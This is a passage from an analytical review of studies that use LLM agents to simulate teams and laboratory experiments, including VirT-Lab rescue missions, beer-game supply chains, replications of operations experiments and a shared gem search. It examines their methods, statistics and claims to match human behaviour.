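The simulated companies and villages described so far had no human counterparts doing the same work. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and their collaborators compared VirT-Lab, a system for simulating teams, with human teams in *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher et al., 2025). They sent teams of LLM agents on a rescue mission modelled on one that people had played in the video game Minecraft, then gave the agents a survey adapted from the one the people had answered.

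### From a description to a mission

VirT-Lab is for people who don't want to write code. A user describes a scenario, such as a search for two missing people, in plain language, and VirT-Lab asks about anything unclear. GPT-4o-mini then suggests rooms and objects and writes profiles for the agents, whose roles, backstories and personalities the user can edit. Ordinary code draws a two-dimensional map by repeatedly splitting a rectangle into smaller areas. The LLM also writes a function that checks at every time step whether the team has reached its goal.

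During the mission, VirT-Lab gives each agent its location, its surroundings, the places it has visited and the result of its last action. The agent can act, start a conversation or do nothing. If a medic replies that it will treat the victim in the room, for example, one LLM call turns that sentence into a verb and an object, and another checks whether the action is possible. If it isn't, VirT-Lab prompts the agent again. Taillandier and colleagues recommend a separate check of this kind, but VirT-Lab uses an LLM for the check too. Since VirT-Lab stores the map as a grid, code could determine more reliably whether a door exists.

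Valid actions go to an event scheduler, a queue that orders them by when they take effect. If a transporter starts a 12-step walk at step 100 and a medic starts a 5-step treatment at the same time, the scheduler completes the treatment at step 105 and lets the medic choose another action while the transporter is still walking. After each action, the scheduler updates the map and notifies other agents of the outcome.

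Three other components shape what an agent knows. Memory stores its profile and its experiences during the mission, and code retrieves the entries most similar to the current situation, much as Smallville's relevance score did. Navigation suggests a route to the room the agent wants to reach, and the agent may follow or ignore it. For conversation, an agent chooses whom to talk to, then an LLM predicts who would speak next and ends the exchange once it becomes repetitive.

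### The human mission

The human data come from ASIST, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency programme to develop AI advisors for teams. Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind in artificial social intelligence*. Each of 113 teams of three searched a partly collapsed building. The medic identified and treated injuries, the engineer cleared rubble and knew which rooms might collapse, and the transporter moved fastest and could detect victims from outside a room. Players talked by voice and placed markers that appeared on a shared map. Six AI advisors sent messages to 84 teams, 14 teams had a human advisor, and 15 had none.

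Each mission lasted up to 17 minutes (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, 2023). The building held 20 regular victims and 15 critical ones (*Multi-Timescale Modeling of Human Behavior*, 2022). The medic could stabilise a critical victim only while a teammate stood nearby. The team had to take each victim to the right evacuation zone for the injury, and only the medic could find out which zone that was. Teammates therefore had to share information and sometimes meet in the same place.

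VirT-Lab's version kept the three roles and the 35 victims but simplified much of the rest. Agents carried victims one at a time to a single hospital, and only critical victims needed the medic first. The mission ended when the team had rescued everyone or after 2,000 steps. Almutairi and colleagues do not describe a rule requiring two agents at a critical victim.

### Twenty missions and a survey

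The researchers ran 20 simulated missions. They based the agents on the human participants' average scores, then gave the agents in ten teams high trust in their teammates and those in the other ten low trust. Afterwards each agent rated its team from 1 to 10 on questions covering six dimensions: communication, coordination, trust in the team, emerging leadership, collective self-efficacy (confidence in what the team can do together) and team processes.

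The agents' ratings were lower than the people's on all six measures. The gaps were widest for coordination and emerging leadership and narrowest for trust. Almutairi and colleagues conclude that the simulated teams showed real team dynamics in a weaker form.

Before comparing the ratings, they had to convert the human ones, because people had answered on different scales. They don't give the formula. The usual one for a scale with k points is

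new rating = 1 + 9 × (old rating − 1) / (k − 1)

A 5 out of 7 becomes 7, and a 4 out of 5 becomes 7.75. The conversion lines up the ends of the scales but doesn't ensure that the answers in between mean the same thing. A person who chooses 6 out of 7 gets a converted score of 8.5, while an agent with the same opinion might simply answer 7. A difference in how people and GPT-4o-mini use rating scales could therefore lower all the agents' scores at once, which is the pattern the researchers found. Giving the agents the original questions on the original scales would remove part of the problem.

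The narrow gap in trust is the simulation's best result, and Almutairi and colleagues take it to mean that the agents approximated how people judged their teammates' reliability. But the researchers had set trust high in half the missions and low in the other half, so the average answer partly depends on the levels they chose.

The people and the agents may not have been rating the same thing. The agents rated how comfortable they felt "depending on the team" and whether "the team's recommendations" had improved the score. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) lists nearly identical questions from a later ASIST experiment on bomb disposal, but there people were rating their AI advisor. If the rescue survey used the same questions, the comparison is between people's trust in an advisor and agents' trust in one another. An earlier paper on the system supports this suspicion. In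 *VirtLab*, Almutairi, Chiang and colleagues (2025) report a comparison with the same design. The gap there is narrowest for "trust in the navigation directions", which they treat as a measure of how agents perceived an AI teammate.

People's ratings also depend on how well the mission went. In the bomb-disposal experiment, teams with higher scores rated their own teamwork higher, while their ratings of the advisor hardly depended on the score. Nearly all of VirT-Lab's rating questions include an instruction to answer "based on this mission's success or failure". An agent on a losing team might therefore rate coordination low even if the team coordinated well. Almutairi and colleagues do not report how many of the 20 missions succeeded, so a difference in results could account for some of the gap.

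### What an agent's rating is evidence of

Researchers survey human teams because people notice things about working together that a log of their movements doesn't record, such as a teammate's reluctance to ask for help. People's answers are imperfect evidence, but they come from those who experienced the teamwork. An LLM agent's rating is generated text that depends on the agent's profile, the memories that the code retrieves and the wording of the question, so it may have little to do with what the agent did.

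A simple control would measure how much the mission affects the survey ratings. The researchers could give GPT-4o-mini the same profile, tell it only whether the team succeeded, and ask the same questions. If the ratings were the same, they would reflect how the model answers questions about teams in general rather than anything about this team.

The VirtLab paper compares one kind of behaviour, the messages that people and agents sent, using software that classifies emotions and types of remark. Joy, sadness, anger and other basic emotions mostly appeared at rates within 3% of the human ones, but fear and anxiety were more common among the agents. Agents made 370% more agreeing remarks than people did, 84% more neutral ones, and 99% fewer that acknowledged a teammate. The frequent agreement resembles Isabella's reluctance to say no in Smallville, and instruction tuning could explain both.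 Acknowledgements may have been rare because the agents were prompted to avoid "repeated or unnecessary communication", which would discourage remarks such as a quick "got it" over a voice channel.

Comparing actions would be more informative than either, and the data exist. *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3*, by Huang, Freeman and colleagues, provides records of the players' actions, with transcripts, audio and video. VirT-Lab logs the full state of the map at every step. A simulated step has no fixed length in seconds, but researchers could compare proportions, such as the share of rooms that two people searched or the share of victims that the transporter carried. Bendell and colleagues suggest that some human teams found and stabilised victims, gathered them in one place, and then moved them out together near the end. Researchers could check whether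 simulated teams ever do the same.

The data could also show whether the simulation predicts which teams do well, but using averages for every agent removes the differences between people needed to check this. Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath (2025), in *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue*, found that angrier teams scored lower and more socially perceptive teams scored higher. Researchers could build one simulated team from each real team's traits and check whether the simulated scores follow the same pattern.

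### Removing one component at a time

Almutairi and colleagues also ran ablations, with three missions for each version of the system on the easiest map.

| Version | Victims rescued, of 35 | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 35 | 730.67 |
| No communication | 35 | 718.33 |
| No memory | 35 | 1,061.66 |
| No event scheduler | 20.67 | over 2,000 |
| No navigation | 14 | over 2,000 |

Agents without memory took 331 more steps (45%) than agents with it, a difference far larger than the variation between runs. Almutairi and colleagues attribute the delay to agents searching the same places again.

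Removing navigation had the largest effect. Agents could then see only the adjacent rooms, and they covered 38.6% of the map. They rescued exactly 14 victims in all three runs, which suggests that they kept getting stuck in the same part of the building. GPT-4o-mini evidently couldn't plan a route through the building by itself, so much of the full team's success came from the pathfinding code. Similarly, the GPT-4o ants foraged well once code compared the scents for them.

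The scheduler's effect is harder to interpret. Almutairi and colleagues replaced it with a round-robin procedure, in which agents act in turn, and the team covered 61.4% of the map. They describe this as a test of temporal coordination, but the agents may have coordinated just as well as before and run out of time. In the full system, five agents worked in parallel for about 731 steps, or some 3,650 agent-steps. If only one agent can act at a time, 2,000 steps provide about 55% of that, enough to rescue 19 victims at the same rate, and the team rescued 20.67.

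### A task that can be done in silence

Teams that could not talk finished 12 steps sooner on average than teams that could. With three runs of each version, the standard error of that difference is about 40 steps, so it doesn't show that talking slowed the agents down, only that talking gave them no large advantage. Almutairi and colleagues reach the same conclusion and call the task relatively simple.

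The ablations almost certainly used the same set-up as a separate test of VirT-Lab with larger teams, because the full system's figures, 730.67 steps with a standard deviation of 44.79, are identical to those for five agents on the easy map in that test. Every agent there was a transporter, with no medic or engineer, and every victim was in stable condition, so nobody needed treatment. Each agent could find a victim and carry them to the hospital without help, which may explain why the task was so simple.

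The test of team size shows how easily such a task divides.

| Agents on the easy map | Mean steps to rescue all 35 | Agents × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,902.67 | 3,805 |
| 3 | 1,309.67 | 3,929 |
| 4 | 904.33 | 3,617 |
| 5 | 730.67 | 3,653 |

The total work hardly changed with team size. Larger teams finished sooner, as they would if each member had taken a share of the rooms. Each agent performed fewer actions in a larger team, which Almutairi and colleagues suggest reflects a division of labour. But agents with the same job who share a fixed number of victims will each do less when there are more of them. There was only one role, so the agents could not divide labour as the ants did.

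Agents may also have learned about one another's work without talking, because the scheduler notifies other agents when an action changes the map. The researchers could test whether these notices replaced conversation by turning both off.

People doing the original mission seem to have benefited more from talking. Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, sorted 222 missions by 111 ASIST teams into eight groups, using only the words in the transcripts. The groups accounted for 18.5% of the variation in scores, or 25.4% with a better method, and their average scores ranged from 421 to 635. Teams that spoke more words also tended to score higher, as the 2025 study found. Talking may not have caused the higher scores, because teams that find more victims have more to talk about, and the four highest-scoring groups consisted mostly of second missions, when the players had more practice.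 Still, the human results don't suggest that a silent team would do just as well.

Other experiments use tasks in which teammates need each other. *Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams* (2025) describes 34 human teams of four on a similar rescue mission. Some victims were always under rubble, which an engineer had to clear before a medic could help. The most critical victims needed an engineer and a medic beside them at the same time, and were available only in the first three minutes. In the ASIST bomb-disposal experiment, some bombs required tools of three colours in a set order, but nobody could carry more than two colours. Using the first tool started a 15-second countdown, so a player who began alone could not finish. It would be much more surprising if agents did as well without communication as with it on tasks like these.

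VirT-Lab could test whether the agents' messages have any effect by running the three-role version of its existing mission with and without conversation, and with the rule that a critical victim needs two people.

### Two explanations for weaker teamwork

Almutairi and colleagues give two reasons why the agents rated their teamwork lower than people did. One is that human teams build up shared memories of successes, failures and roles, while VirT-Lab's agents remember nothing from before the current mission. But the ASIST teams were formed for the experiment and completed only two missions, so they had little shared history, although each player had a lifetime of experience working with others. Running the agents through a second mission with their memories of the first intact would show whether that experience narrows the gap.

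The other reason is that agents talk less as the scenario becomes more complex, which leaves them fewer chances to align their goals. Five agents held an average of 61 conversations on the easy map, 42 on the medium one and 31 on the hard one. But this decline is between simulated maps in the team-size test, where all the agents were transporters, so it cannot by itself explain why agents and people differed on a single rescue mission.

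The prompt is a more direct explanation for the lack of conversation. It tells agents to focus on direct actions and to contact each other only if it is "absolutely essential" to the task or if they have to coordinate urgent information. Agents that follow this instruction will talk little and may then reasonably report that the team did not coordinate much. The researchers did not report results without the instruction, so it could be the reason for the low ratings.

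The VirT-Lab paper describes the system as a sandbox that complements experiments with people rather than replacing them. Another version of the work, *Enabling User-Created Multi-Agent Simulations*, presents it as a way to study how environments shape agents' behaviour and intelligence. The ablations support that use better than they support claims about human teams, because removing the route directions changed the agents' results far more than removing their conversations did.

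### What twelve users thought

Almutairi and colleagues asked 12 people to create a scenario, watch it run and answer questions. Five were novices at this kind of simulation, four had intermediate experience and three were experts. The participants gave ratings from 1 to 5.

| | Novices | Intermediate | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Trust in the system | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
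| Realism of agents and teams | 3.6 | 3.25 | 3.0 |
| Willingness to adopt it | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Users liked being able to test an idea quickly. One expert who knew NetLogo well said they could not have coded in ten minutes what VirT-Lab produced in that time. But large missions take much longer to run, averaging 12 hours with five agents on the hardest map.

The realism ratings are evidence of face validity only, and with three experts the differences between groups are uncertain. One expert found it realistic that agents checked nearby rooms before going further, but thought some of their movements looked random. An intermediate user found that agents' interview answers "didn't always match what they did", which is a problem because the study's main comparison with people relies on such answers.

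Experts trusted VirT-Lab less than novices did, which is still a reason for caution because VirT-Lab is aimed at people without technical experience, and the novices were the least likely to notice its faults. Several users wanted to see what VirT-Lab sent to the LLM and what came back, and Almutairi and colleagues suggest a developer mode that displays the prompts, the retrieved memories and the model's replies. One expert wanted agents to tie their answers to actual events in the mission instead of "generic personality templates".

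## Simulated laboratory experiments: supply chains and shared search

VirT-Lab compared agents with people mainly through survey answers. Laboratory experiments allow a stricter comparison because participants repeatedly make the same kind of decision and the results are numerical. Researchers can give LLM agents nearly the same instructions that people received and check whether the results match. Two such experiments concern coordination. In one, four firms in a supply chain try to meet demand without talking to each other. In the other, members of a group search for something valuable and can learn from each other's finds.

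### The beer game

The beer distribution game originated at MIT in the 1960s, according to *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025). Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how much beer to order from the next firm up the chain, and the factory decides how much to brew. An order usually takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more to arrive. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each unit in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each unit that a player owes but can't yet deliver costs $1.

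Orders typically swing more widely the further a firm is from the customer, which is known as the bullwhip effect. A simplified example without delays shows how it arises. Suppose every firm sells 4 units a week and keeps 4 in stock. Each firm orders enough to replace what it has just sold and to make its stock equal to its latest sales. Customers then start buying 5. The retailer needs 5 to replace its sales and 1 more to raise its stock, so it orders 6. The wholesaler has now sold 6, so it orders 6 to replace them and 2 more for its own stock, and so on up the chain.

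| | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Retailer orders | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Wholesaler orders | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Distributor orders | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Factory brews | 4 | 20 | 0 |

One extra unit of demand leads the factory to brew 20 units and then none. Delays make this worse if players forget what they have already ordered. A player who is 4 units short and orders 4 waits four weeks for them. If they look only at the empty shelf and order another 4 each week, they will have ordered 16 by the time the first 4 arrive.

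*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) recounts how researchers separated the causes of the bullwhip effect. An influential analysis attributed the effect to demand forecasting, ordering in batches, rationing and price changes. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue then removed all four from the beer game and told every player how customer demand varied. The effect remained, and they traced it partly to players not fully counting the beer they had already ordered.

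### LLM agents in the four roles

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), Jiang, Hong and colleagues replaced all four players with LLM agents. Customer demand was a random whole number from 0 to 8, and each game lasted 20 rounds. The prompt told each agent its stock, backlog, arriving deliveries and the latest order from its customer, then asked for its own order as a whole number. It did not assign a personality. The researchers used two models without built-in reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and a reasoning model from each of the same developers, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. They ran each version of the game 32 times.

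The agents produced a clear bullwhip effect. In chains where all four agents ran on the same model, order variance (the average squared distance from the mean) rose by 74% to 82% along the chain. Customer demand has a variance of about 6.7, so a player who passed on each order unchanged would have about the same variance. The table shows the variance of individual players' orders, including those of people at two universities in a replication of Croson and Donohue's experiment. In the "sharing" games, players could see every firm's inventory.

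| Players | Median, no sharing | Median, sharing | Mean, no sharing | Mean, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 | 39.4 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 29.4 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 31.4 | 13.7 |
| People, UT Dallas | 20.5 | 17.6 | 8,434 | 4,347 |
| People, UW–Madison | 30.9 | 19.8 | 1,148 | 4,647 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that LLM agents are much more stable than people, but the large gap is only in the mean variance of orders. The median GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3 agent ordered about as erratically as the median person at UT Dallas. A few people placed wild orders, which raised the human means. A variance of 8,434 implies swings of about 90 units, in a game where customers never buy more than 8. The simulation therefore matched ordinary players fairly well but did not reproduce the extreme ones, who would do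 the most damage in a real supply chain.

Sharing information lowered the variance in all four LLM groups, with p-values from below 0.001 to 0.044 on a rank-based test. Among people, the same test gave p-values of 0.048 at UW–Madison and 0.221 at UT Dallas. Jiang and colleagues suggest that LLM agents may be a more sensitive way to detect such effects. However, GPT-4.1's median variance fell by 10%, compared with 14% at UT Dallas. Agents vary less than people, so an effect of that size is easier to detect among them, but that doesn't make it more certain among people.

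The standing instructions also differed between the two conditions. Agents with shared information were told to use it to make "globally optimal decisions", while those without it were told to rely on their own local state. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking agents to think about the whole chain. Jiang and colleagues could test this by giving the "globally optimal" instruction to agents that see only their own stock.

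### Why the agents over-order

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether agents, like people, neglect beer on order, meaning beer they have ordered but not yet received. They estimated how much an agent reduces its order for each extra unit in stock and for each extra unit on order. A player who counts both properly would reduce orders equally for either. In every version of the game, the agents responded less to beer on order than to beer in stock.

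They compared this with agents that don't use an LLM. A coded rule that set a target stock from recent demand produced no significant bullwhip effect and no neglect of the supply line, so the game's delays don't force the effect on every player, and the LLM's choices matter. But agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) showed both the bullwhip effect and the neglect, though they had learned nothing from human writing. Making the same mistake as people is therefore weak evidence that an LLM agent reasons as people do.

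### One stronger agent in the chain

The researchers then placed a single reasoning model at each position in turn in a chain of weaker models, and the bullwhip effect remained in every case. Without shared information, a stronger wholesaler, distributor or factory lowered its own costs but raised the chain's total cost above the total for four weak agents. A stronger retailer, which sees real demand, helped moderately. Replacing all four weak agents with reasoning models helped most, reducing the total cost from 751 to 487 with DeepSeek and from 642 to 567 with GPT.

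Jiang and colleagues explain this by short-sightedness and self-interest. An agent that reasons well from a distorted order may react to it more strongly and pass on a larger distortion. The evidence for self-interest is weaker, because the researchers gave each agent the goal of minimising its own costs, so an agent that did this was following the rules of the game. Croson and Donohue's players tried to minimise their team's costs, and repeating the mixed chains with that goal would show whether a stronger agent still harms the others.

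### Reliable on average, unreliable from run to run

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, ran a 25-week beer game 30 times with the same customer demand. With GPT-5 mini, the average total cost was 3,927, but the worst run cost 8,644. The differences between runs grew at each stage from the retailer to the factory and from week to week, because an early difference in one order changes the stock levels that later decisions depend on. The researchers call this the "agent bullwhip". Taking the most common answer out of 10 or 100 replies didn't reduce it. They conclude that the models lack a consistent ordering policy, so more samples repeat the same poor reasoning.

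Long and colleagues wanted agents that run supply chains well, and compared them with more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Without any special help, Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, had supply chain costs 77% lower than the student teams'. GPT-4o mini's costs were roughly double the students'. Qwen's result is promising for a firm looking for an ordering system, but neither model is a good stand-in for students because both models' costs were so different from theirs.

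In their experiments, telling every agent the current customer demand lowered costs with all four models tested, by 7% to 38%. Sharing inventory levels, which had helped in Jiang and colleagues' game, brought little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

### Nine experiments and eleven models

A simulation could match the human result of a single experiment by luck. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and Zhao used language models to repeat nine experiments on how people manage stock, bid in auctions, forecast demand and react to queues. All nine came from a large replication project with human participants, which also supplied the beer game data above. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, but no reasoning models. They counted an experiment as reproduced if the simulated effect had the same direction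 as the human one and a p-value below 0.01.

The best two models, Qwen 2.5 with 32 and 72 billion parameters, reproduced seven of the nine. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, reproduced one. Across all models, the agents reproduced 54 of 99 combinations of model and experiment. The rate was 67% where each participant decided alone and 39% where participants affected each other. (The appendix contains statistics that contradict a few of the verdicts, including one for the beer game, so these counts are approximate.)

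Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reproduced the benefit of sharing information in the beer game. With GPT-4, the retailer and wholesaler ordered more steadily when they could see everyone's stock, but the distributor and factory ordered more erratically. DeepSeek-V3 failed the test here but passed it in Jiang and colleagues' version, so the difference must come from the set-up, such as the prompt, the length of the game or the information shared. The 0.01 threshold was also strict, as neither human site would have met it, nor would three of Jiang and colleagues' four LLM groups.

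No model reproduced both findings of an experiment on queues. Four customers arrive one after another and may order a product of unknown quality. The delivery time reveals how many earlier customers bought it. If some customers know the quality, a short wait suggests the product is bad, because nobody who knew has bought it. In that case, people become less likely to buy at short waits and are less put off by long ones. DeepSeek-V3 reproduced only the second finding. When some customers might know the quality, its purchase rate at a three-week wait rose from 0.7% to 89.1%, but it nearly always bought at one week. GPT-4 reproduced only the first. Its purchase rate at one week fell from 100% to 11.7%, but it treated longer waits only as a drawback.

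### The same effect with a different spread

A very simple rule can be enough to reproduce a human bias. In one experiment, participants chose how much stock to buy before learning demand, which could be anything from 1 to 300 units. Profit is highest on average at 225 units for a high-margin product and 75 for a low-margin one. People order too little of the first and too much of the second, and nearly all the models did the same. Qwen 32B did so while ordering almost the same amount of each, averaging 150 units of the high-margin product and 146 of the low-margin one. An agent that ignored the margins and always ordered 150 would also make both errors.

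The forecasting experiment, which all 11 models passed, has a similar weakness. It measures how far a forecaster adjusts after an error, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way to the latest figure). The best value is 0 when demand is stable and 0.94 when it shifts a lot. People overreact in the first case and underreact in the second, and a model passes if it does the same, so any value between 0 and 0.94 passes both tests. GPT-4 passed with averages of 0.16 and 0.33, although people averaged 0.59 and 0.89.

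Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared whole sets of answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which answers in one set would have to change to match the other. For the high-margin product, the distance from people's orders was 35 units for Llama 3.3 70B and 85 for GPT-4. People's orders covered most of the range, while the models' orders clustered at a few values. For Llama 70B, differences in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance in four of the nine experiments, including the beer game.

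Raising the temperature, which makes replies more random, can narrow this gap. With the best settings for each experiment, the distance for Qwen 32B fell by between 12% and 76%. However, the best settings differed between experiments, and at high temperatures the model often failed to give a usable answer. Finding the best settings also required the human answers, so a modeller without human data couldn't tune a simulation this way. Added randomness may also widen the spread without reproducing the reasons people differ. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first mostly moved the average answer and had little effect on the spread.

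### Searching for a diamond

*Theorizing with Large Language Models* (Tranchero, Brenninkmeijer and colleagues, 2024) simulated a shared search in which five participants choose among five mountains. Three mountains hide a topaz, one hides a more valuable ruby, and one hides a diamond, the most valuable gem. Participants choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices. Everyone then learns what the chosen mountains contained and chooses again. Participants who pick the same mountain each get the gem's full value, so there is no penalty for following others.

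In some rounds, participants know from the start what one mountain contains. Surprisingly, groups of people shown the ruby earn less than groups shown nothing. An example with made-up values shows why. Suppose a topaz is worth $2, the ruby $8 and the diamond $12. If the ruby's location is known, exploring one of the other four mountains pays $4.50 on average, so an explorer gives up $3.50 in the first stage. The explorer has a one in four chance of finding the diamond, which would add $4 to their second choice, an average gain of $1. Exploring isn't worth it for one person, but all five participants would benefit from the find, so the group would gain $5 on average for a cost of $3.50. Tranchero and colleagues call this the "streetlight effect", after the man who looks for his keys under a lamp post because the light is better there.

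They replaced the participants with GPT-4 agents for 500 rounds and compared them with 1,400 rounds played by 350 people.

| What the group is shown | Earnings, people | Earnings, GPT-4 | Found the diamond, people | Found the diamond, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| A topaz | 72% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| The ruby | 58% | 61% | 46% | 3% |
| The diamond | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

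Human and GPT-4 earnings, shown as a percentage of the maximum, match closely, including the fall when the group sees the ruby. But in that case 46% of human groups still found the diamond, against 3% of GPT-4 groups. Earnings are similar because exploring costs money in the first stage and earns some of it back in the second. In interviews, some people said they had explored out of boredom, and others said they had chosen at random. Theory predicts that purely rational players would never find the diamond here, so GPT-4 was closer to the theory than to the people. As in the beer game, the agents reproduced the main effect but not the odd behavior of some people, which here led to nearly every breakthrough.

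### Changing the rules of the search

Tranchero and colleagues then used the agents to explore versions of the experiment that nobody had run with people. They simulated 3,800 rounds in all for about $2,125, and estimated that paying human participants would have cost $375,000.

The ruby still kept agents from exploring with up to 30 agents or 30 mountains, and when the gems were worth a million times as much. Hiding how many gems of each kind there were made no difference either. The effect disappeared when agents who chose the same mountain had to split the gem. In the example above, five agents sharing the ruby would get $1.60 each, less than a topaz. This result follows fairly directly from the payoffs, but the original theory had left out the possibility of splitting the reward. The streetlight effect may therefore be weaker where firms compete for the same discovery.

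In the larger groups, some agents justified choosing the ruby by pointing out how many others had chosen it. The researchers propose social conformity as a new mechanism. The simulation can't test this, because groups of five already did almost no exploring, so conformity could hardly reduce it further. Like the VirT-Lab agents' survey answers, the explanations may also have little to do with what the agents did. A better test would make all agents choose at the same time, so that none could see the others' choices.

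In other versions, the researchers told some agents to love risk, to care about the group or to look for the diamond. Exploration rose with the number of such agents, as the instructions would suggest. More interestingly, when some agents loved risk, the others explored more too. If people do the same, a group would need fewer risk-takers than expected. Researchers could test this in a laboratory.

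Tranchero and colleagues write that such simulated findings are ideas to test, not real-world evidence that could refute a theory, and that researchers ultimately need to check them with human subjects or observational data.

### Have the models already read the answers?

An LLM's training text may include the experiments that researchers later ask it to simulate, so an agent that reproduces a famous result might be repeating what it has read. This is a particular concern for the beer game, which teachers and researchers have written about for decades. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate reasoning from traces of training, because the training data of commercial models are hidden.

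Tranchero and colleagues answered the objection by choosing a new experiment, which two of them had run with colleagues. The working paper appeared in 2024, after the GPT-4 version they used was last updated in December 2023. When they asked GPT-4 to describe the experiment, it gave nonsensical answers. When they asked for the results, it predicted that groups shown the ruby would earn 75% of the maximum, the same as groups shown nothing, so it missed the main finding that the agents it simulated had reproduced.

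This is good evidence that the agents weren't reproducing the paper from their training data. GPT-4's training data could still have included earlier writing on the streetlight effect, although its wrong prediction suggests that it didn't apply the idea. The same safeguard may not hold for models trained since 2024, because their training data may include the paper itself.

Zhang and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt that models simply recite published findings. Croson and Donohue published their experiment in 2006, so the models were probably trained on descriptions of it, yet nine of the 11 failed to reproduce the benefit of sharing information. Training could also make agents behave less like people. A model trained on advice about playing the beer game well may order more sensibly than a person playing for the first time, which would contribute to the missing extremes in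 Jiang and colleagues' data.

A disguised version of the game would help separate these possibilities. Researchers could turn the brewery into a chain of hospital suppliers, change the costs and delays, and run the new version with both people and agents. If the agents match people in the familiar game but not in the disguised one, the original match probably came partly from memorization.

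## When the organisation being modelled contains AI agents

Some people who played the beer game placed enormous orders, which the LLM agents did not reproduce. That gap is serious if the agents stand in for people, but it matters much less to a brewery that plans to let GPT-4.1 place its orders, because the same program would be placing orders in the simulation and in the brewery.

Researchers who simulate a team of LLM agents don't have to show that the agents behave like people, but they still have to show that the simulated setting resembles the one where the agents will work. The two settings may differ in their tasks, prompts, tools, team size, harness or underlying model. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) argues the claim in its title, so a company that switches to a stronger model might no longer need the team it tested.

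### Team size and speed

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, treat an LLM team as a distributed system, meaning several computers that work on one job and exchange messages. Engineers have studied for decades how such systems speed up and how they fail. One of their basic results is Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for computers with several processors. It limits how much faster N workers can finish a job of fixed size:

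S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

Here S is the speed-up and p is the share of the work that several workers can do at the same time. Suppose one agent needs 100 minutes for a job, and 80 minutes of that work can be split among agents. With five agents, the split part takes 16 minutes and the rest still takes 20. The job takes 36 minutes, a speed-up of about 2.8. Ten agents would reach about 3.6, and the speed-up could not exceed 5 however many agents were added.

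To test the law, Mieczkowski and colleagues had teams of one to five agents write 20 short Python functions. They used three small software libraries, for numerical calculations, sales data and drawing shapes. Some functions formed a chain, in which each one used the one before it. In the numerical library, for example, the variance function used the mean function. The researchers varied p by changing the length of the chain. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

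In the first experiment, ordinary code assigned the functions before work began and gave the whole chain to one agent. The table shows Amdahl's limit for five agents. The last column gives a different limit, because Amdahl's law assumes that the other workers wait while someone does the part that can't be shared, and these agents could write independent functions while a teammate worked through the chain.

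| Task set | Functions in the chain | Independent functions | Amdahl's limit | Limit if nobody has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

The last column assumes that every function takes the same time. In the mixed set, four agents can finish the ten independent functions before the fifth finishes the chain, so the job takes as long as ten functions instead of twenty.

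On the highly parallel tasks, where agents could share much of the work, Mieczkowski and colleagues measured a mean speed-up of 2.19, significantly below Amdahl's limit. They don't state the team size behind this mean. If it covers teams of two to five equally, the matching limit is 2.74 and the teams fell about 20% short. If it covers only teams of five, they fell almost 40% short. On the highly serial tasks, where agents could share little of the work, the mean was 1.13, close to the limits of 1.11 to 1.19 for teams of two to five.

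The study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, concludes that LLM teams follow the classical laws. The order of the three task sets is weak evidence for that, because the researchers built that order into the tasks. Coded agents that took a fixed time per function would have produced the same order. The shortfall on the parallel tasks does come from the LLMs, but Amdahl's law doesn't predict its size.

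Another law, which Mieczkowski and colleagues leave for future work, could predict a shortfall. Neil Gunther's Universal Scalability Law adds a cost for keeping every pair of workers up to date:

S = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

α measures how much workers hold each other up by waiting, and β measures the cost of keeping each pair consistent. If β is zero and α is 1 − p, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. With illustrative values of α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, two agents reach a speed-up of 1.67 and four reach 2.11, but ten reach only 1.56. Researchers could estimate α and β from small teams and then check the forecast on larger ones, which would be a much harder test than a ceiling that no team is expected to reach.

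Size can also change what a group decides. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports that interaction among LLMs can magnify individual biases or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects change nonlinearly as the group grows. A company that plans to run 50 agents may therefore get misleading results from a test with five.

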